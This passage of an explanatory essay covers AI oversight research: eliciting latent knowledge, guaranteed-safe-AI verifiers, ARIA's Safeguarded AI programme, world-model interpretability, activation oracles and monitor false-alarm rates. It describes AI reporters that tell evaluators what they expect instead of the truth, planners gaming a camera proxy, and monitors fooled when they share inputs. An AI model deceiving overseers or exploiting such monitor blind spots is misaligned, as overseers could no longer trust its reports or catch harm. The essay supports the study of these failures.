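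- **Complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to locate a few concepts. But the human model has a fixed size, and translation could become more complicated without limit as the AI's world model grows.
- **Reading late results.** A human simulator needs the predicted video, which the world model computes last, so the penalty would apply to reporters that rely on late results. But suppose a thief hacks the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody could ever notice. The reporter can tell early on that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the model has worked out whether the theft happens.
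- **Computing time.** A direct translator can reuse the world model's reasoning, while a human simulator has to do its own. Christiano and colleagues find this the more hopeful approach, because they can't rule out a set of training questions that would make honesty the cheaper option.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but they don't show that it probably would. The argument alone doesn't settle which reporter ordinary training would produce.

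The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, later ran a contest for new ideas. *ELK prize results* describes one approach that uses pairs of situations with identical pictures. The diamond is safe in one, while in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer both times, so the method rewards reporters whose answers differ. A reporter could presumably also earn this reward by reacting to an irrelevant difference between the situations.

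Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the original argument into a theorem. They call an answer y to a question about Y *honest* if the AI considers no other answer ŷ more probable, given what it has observed:

P_AI(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_AI(Y = ŷ | observations) for every ŷ.

In the vault problem, the AI might put the chance that the diamond is still there at 2%, while someone who has seen only the video might put it at 97%. The AI's honest answer is that the diamond is gone, but if it has learned to match that person's judgement, it will say the diamond is still there.

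Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern the AI can learn, every AI that does as well as possible in training will copy the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an AI that copies the evaluator or one that doesn't.

This second result applies only to training methods that don't distinguish between AIs that perform equally well, so it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network, such as the penalties above. But the theorem also assumes that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables. An AI with no concept of a diamond would be even harder to question. Friedl and colleagues list the main lines of work since 2021 as tests for ELK methods, tools that read a language model's beliefs from its activations, and designs meant to make an AI honest from the start. They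 don't offer a solution.

### Accurate predictions and unsafe actions

The vault is an extreme case of a general problem. In their October 2026 review, Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can infer safety from a world model's accuracy alone, because a prediction affects the world only through the decisions based on it. In their example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state loses track of the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in the controls may leave too little time to stop.

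Suppose the robot is moving at 2 metres per second when the obstacle comes into view 1.5 metres ahead. If it takes 0.4 seconds to react, it covers 0.8 metres before it starts to brake. If braking takes another metre, the robot hits the obstacle. The model's average accuracy would barely change if it was right about every other object on the journey, and about this one as soon as it was visible.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend tracing errors through six stages: the data, the model's memory, its predictions, the planner's choice, the action and the feedback from it. An overseer who checks only the predictions leaves the other five stages unchecked.

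Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that a safety case depends on assumptions that the model usually doesn't contain. Engineers may have approved a self-driving car for use in good visibility with working sensors. A model can learn that collisions are more common in fog without representing that the approval no longer applies.

### Guaranteed safe AI

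In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers to state such assumptions in a form others can check. They argue that testing can't justify enough confidence in a powerful AI, since testers can miss rare failures and the world changes after the tests. For example, OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

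Instead, they propose that such systems carry a quantitative guarantee, based on three components:

- A *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain those effects are.
- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

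In the robot's small room, the world model could be the rules of the game, and the specification could be "the robot is never on the red square in the next six moves". The verifier would apply the rules to each proposed plan, reject the upper route at the third move, and accept the lower one. TheoryCoder's planner, which checked only the result of each named step, would have accepted both.

The AI that proposes the plan can be completely unreadable, because the verifier checks the plan against a separate world model. If the AI can act only by submitting plans to the verifier, the overseer also doesn't have to work out which plan the AI chose or whether it will follow that plan, because the system carries out only approved plans. But the guarantee depends on the separate model, so that model has to be both readable and correct.

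Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide:

| Component | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained simulator that nobody can read | models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | the intuitions of human judges | formal rules that cover a wide range of harms |
| Verifier | improvised tests | a proof that people can read and check |

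They also show how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. And ε has to be the error rate on steps in the plans the AI submits, since those plans may exploit the model's errors. The program with the vanishing box showed that a low error rate on random moves isn't enough.

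Critics might say that the world is too complicated to model this accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, an accurate enough world model must be possible.

The last reply seems the weakest because it shows only that an AI could have such a model, not that people could audit it, and the vault problem arises from this gap. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or readability. They propose listing everything a person might do and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. This can make a verifier too cautious to be useful. For example, if the model allows a person to step in front of the robot at any moment, the verifier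 will reject every route through the room.

### Saying what counts as danger

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to define danger. This is easy for a red square and fairly easy for some machines, such as the DNA synthesisers Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, which provably can't make certain pathogens. Defining danger is much harder for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases.

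One alternative is to forbid advice that the AI itself believes is harmful. But to check this, the verifier would need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs, so the problem of the reporter remains.

Another option is to use a measurable stand-in for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in can track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. The vault's camera picture, for example, shows whether the diamond is safe only until a planner starts looking for ways to make the picture look good. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider learning the specification from people's behaviour, but the same behaviour often fits several sets of preferences, even with unlimited data.

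It also matters whether the rule limits total risk or added risk. Suppose a vase has a 2% chance of falling over if the robot does nothing and a 3% chance if the robot drives past. A rule that limits the total risk to 5% would allow the robot to drive past, but a rule that limits the added risk to half a percentage point would not. Someone has to choose between these rules, because the world model doesn't determine which is right.

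### The programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The programme set out to show that powerful AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that such AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

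The programme has since changed course. ARIA cancelled its plan to pay a dedicated team to develop the skills the programme needed, shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that funding such a team made less sense because general AI models had improved faster than expected.

Under Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work will go towards open-source tools that let AI agents build models and proofs on a large scale. Ammann, now the programme's director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

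One project Dalrymple had in mind was a firewall, proven to work correctly, that would protect power grids and water systems. This is easier than checking everything an AI does, because the specification can be narrow and a program's code determines its behaviour far more exactly than any model could describe a city street. But an overseer can't use a verified firewall to learn what an AI agent is planning. The original idea of a gatekeeper for powerful AI in general remains untested.

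### Is reading the world model enough?

Thane Ruthenis, a researcher on the theory of agents, went further in early 2023. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, he argued that being able to read and edit a very capable AI's world model would be enough to make the AI safe, even if its plans, thoughts and values remained hidden.

Ruthenis argues that people care about things like diamonds, while training can usually reward only what sensors measure. With a readable world model, developers could find the AI's own concept of the diamond and define a goal in terms of it. In Ruthenis's view, they could then retrain the AI to pursue this goal, keep only its world model and train a new policy on it, or write a search program that plans with the world model directly.

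Ruthenis also gives reasons to expect that people could read the world model. Under the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, such as "tree", because the world is organised that way. And since many parts of an AI have to use its world model, the model should store information in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could then read everything in the model at once.

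The evidence for this is mixed, as Ruthenis acknowledges. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its text about the tower reflected the change, but its answers about Rome didn't mention the tower. If the model had a single, consistent store of facts, the edit would have changed both. Ruthenis suspects that current models are not yet capable enough to need a unified world model, or that they have one researchers haven't recognised.

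The main objection is that a world model leaves out motives. The two robots had identical forecasts, so an overseer couldn't tell from a robot's world model whether that robot was indifferent to the vase or wanted to break it.

This is a serious problem for forecasting, but less so for Ruthenis's proposal. If developers keep only the world model, they discard the old robot's motives. Retraining the existing AI is riskier, since its old motives might survive. One commenter on the essay calls that route "much more hopeless" than the other two. So Ruthenis offers a way to build a safer agent rather than predict one that is already running.

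The new agent would still need a good goal. Another commenter is optimistic about finding concepts like "chair" in a world model, but doubts that "human values" would be there in a usable form. A third points out that an AI's training affects which concepts it learns, so developers can't expect every AI to have the right ones.

Ruthenis has since revised the plan. *Research Agenda*, the first in a series of posts from September 2025, proposes building a readable world model on its own instead of extracting one from an AI that already has goals. This avoids the question of an existing AI's motives, but it requires creating a capable world model from scratch. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, Ruthenis says that little work has gone into the subproblem of assembling the data.

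### Turning a language model's activity into text

Nobody can yet read the whole world model of a deployed language model, if it has a single one. Anthropic's interpretability team writes that nobody really knows how these models work internally. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, describes a shift towards more practical work on safety problems that researchers can test on today's models.

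Some researchers are trying to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. One tool for this is the *activation oracle*, which Anthropic presented in December 2025. It is a language model trained to answer questions about its own activations. An overseer could ask what the model is trying to do without choosing in advance which facts to look for, as a probe requires.

An activation oracle is in effect a reporter, so the vault problem applies to it. Its answers might describe what the activations contain or just match what a person would expect to hear. Researchers can test it on facts they already know, but those are like the first three rows of the vault table. Even an accurate description of the activations can be a bad forecast. For example, a text description of one of Leela's middle layers might correctly report a queen sacrifice that later layers reject.

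*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tries to read knowledge that a model won't reveal. It recommends using the result alongside other checks in an audit.

### When most alarms are false

Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms if dangerous plans are rare. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 90% of the dangerous plans and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 plans:

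| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are real. If an agent makes 1,000 plans a day, its overseer would get about 51 alarms daily, about one of them real, and would still miss a dangerous plan roughly every ten days.

The monitor's F1 score depends on how common dangerous plans are. On a laboratory test set in which half the plans were dangerous, 95% of its alarms would be real and its F1 score would be 0.92. With one dangerous plan in 1,000, its F1 score is 0.03. The F1 scores in the blue-square experiment also depend partly on how often the agents reached the square.

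To catch 90% of dangerous plans and have nine out of ten alarms be real, the monitor could flag no more than about one safe plan in 10,000. It is more practical to send every flagged plan to a second check. If this check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will leave the overseer 331 alarms, of which 81, or about a quarter, are real. However, the two checks together will miss 19 of the 100 dangerous plans instead of the 10 that one check misses.

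The independence of the two checks matters a great deal because the perfect photograph will fool them both if both rely on the vault's camera. Wang and colleagues warn of the same problem when an evaluator shares its data or internal representation with the system it evaluates. A check that looks at predicted pictures might be better paired with one that reads the agent's activations than with another that looks at the same pictures.

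How an overseer should respond to an alarm also depends on how bad an interruption would be. If 1.8% of alarms are real and interrupting the agent always prevents the harm, interrupting is worthwhile whenever the harm would be more than about 56 times as bad as the interruption. Briefly pausing a coding agent that is about to delete a company's only backup easily meets this standard. Stopping a car in the middle of a motorway may not, because stopping for a false alarm could cause a crash. In the robot's room, the lower route is as short as the upper one, so the overseer could send the robot that way after every alarm without lengthening its trip.
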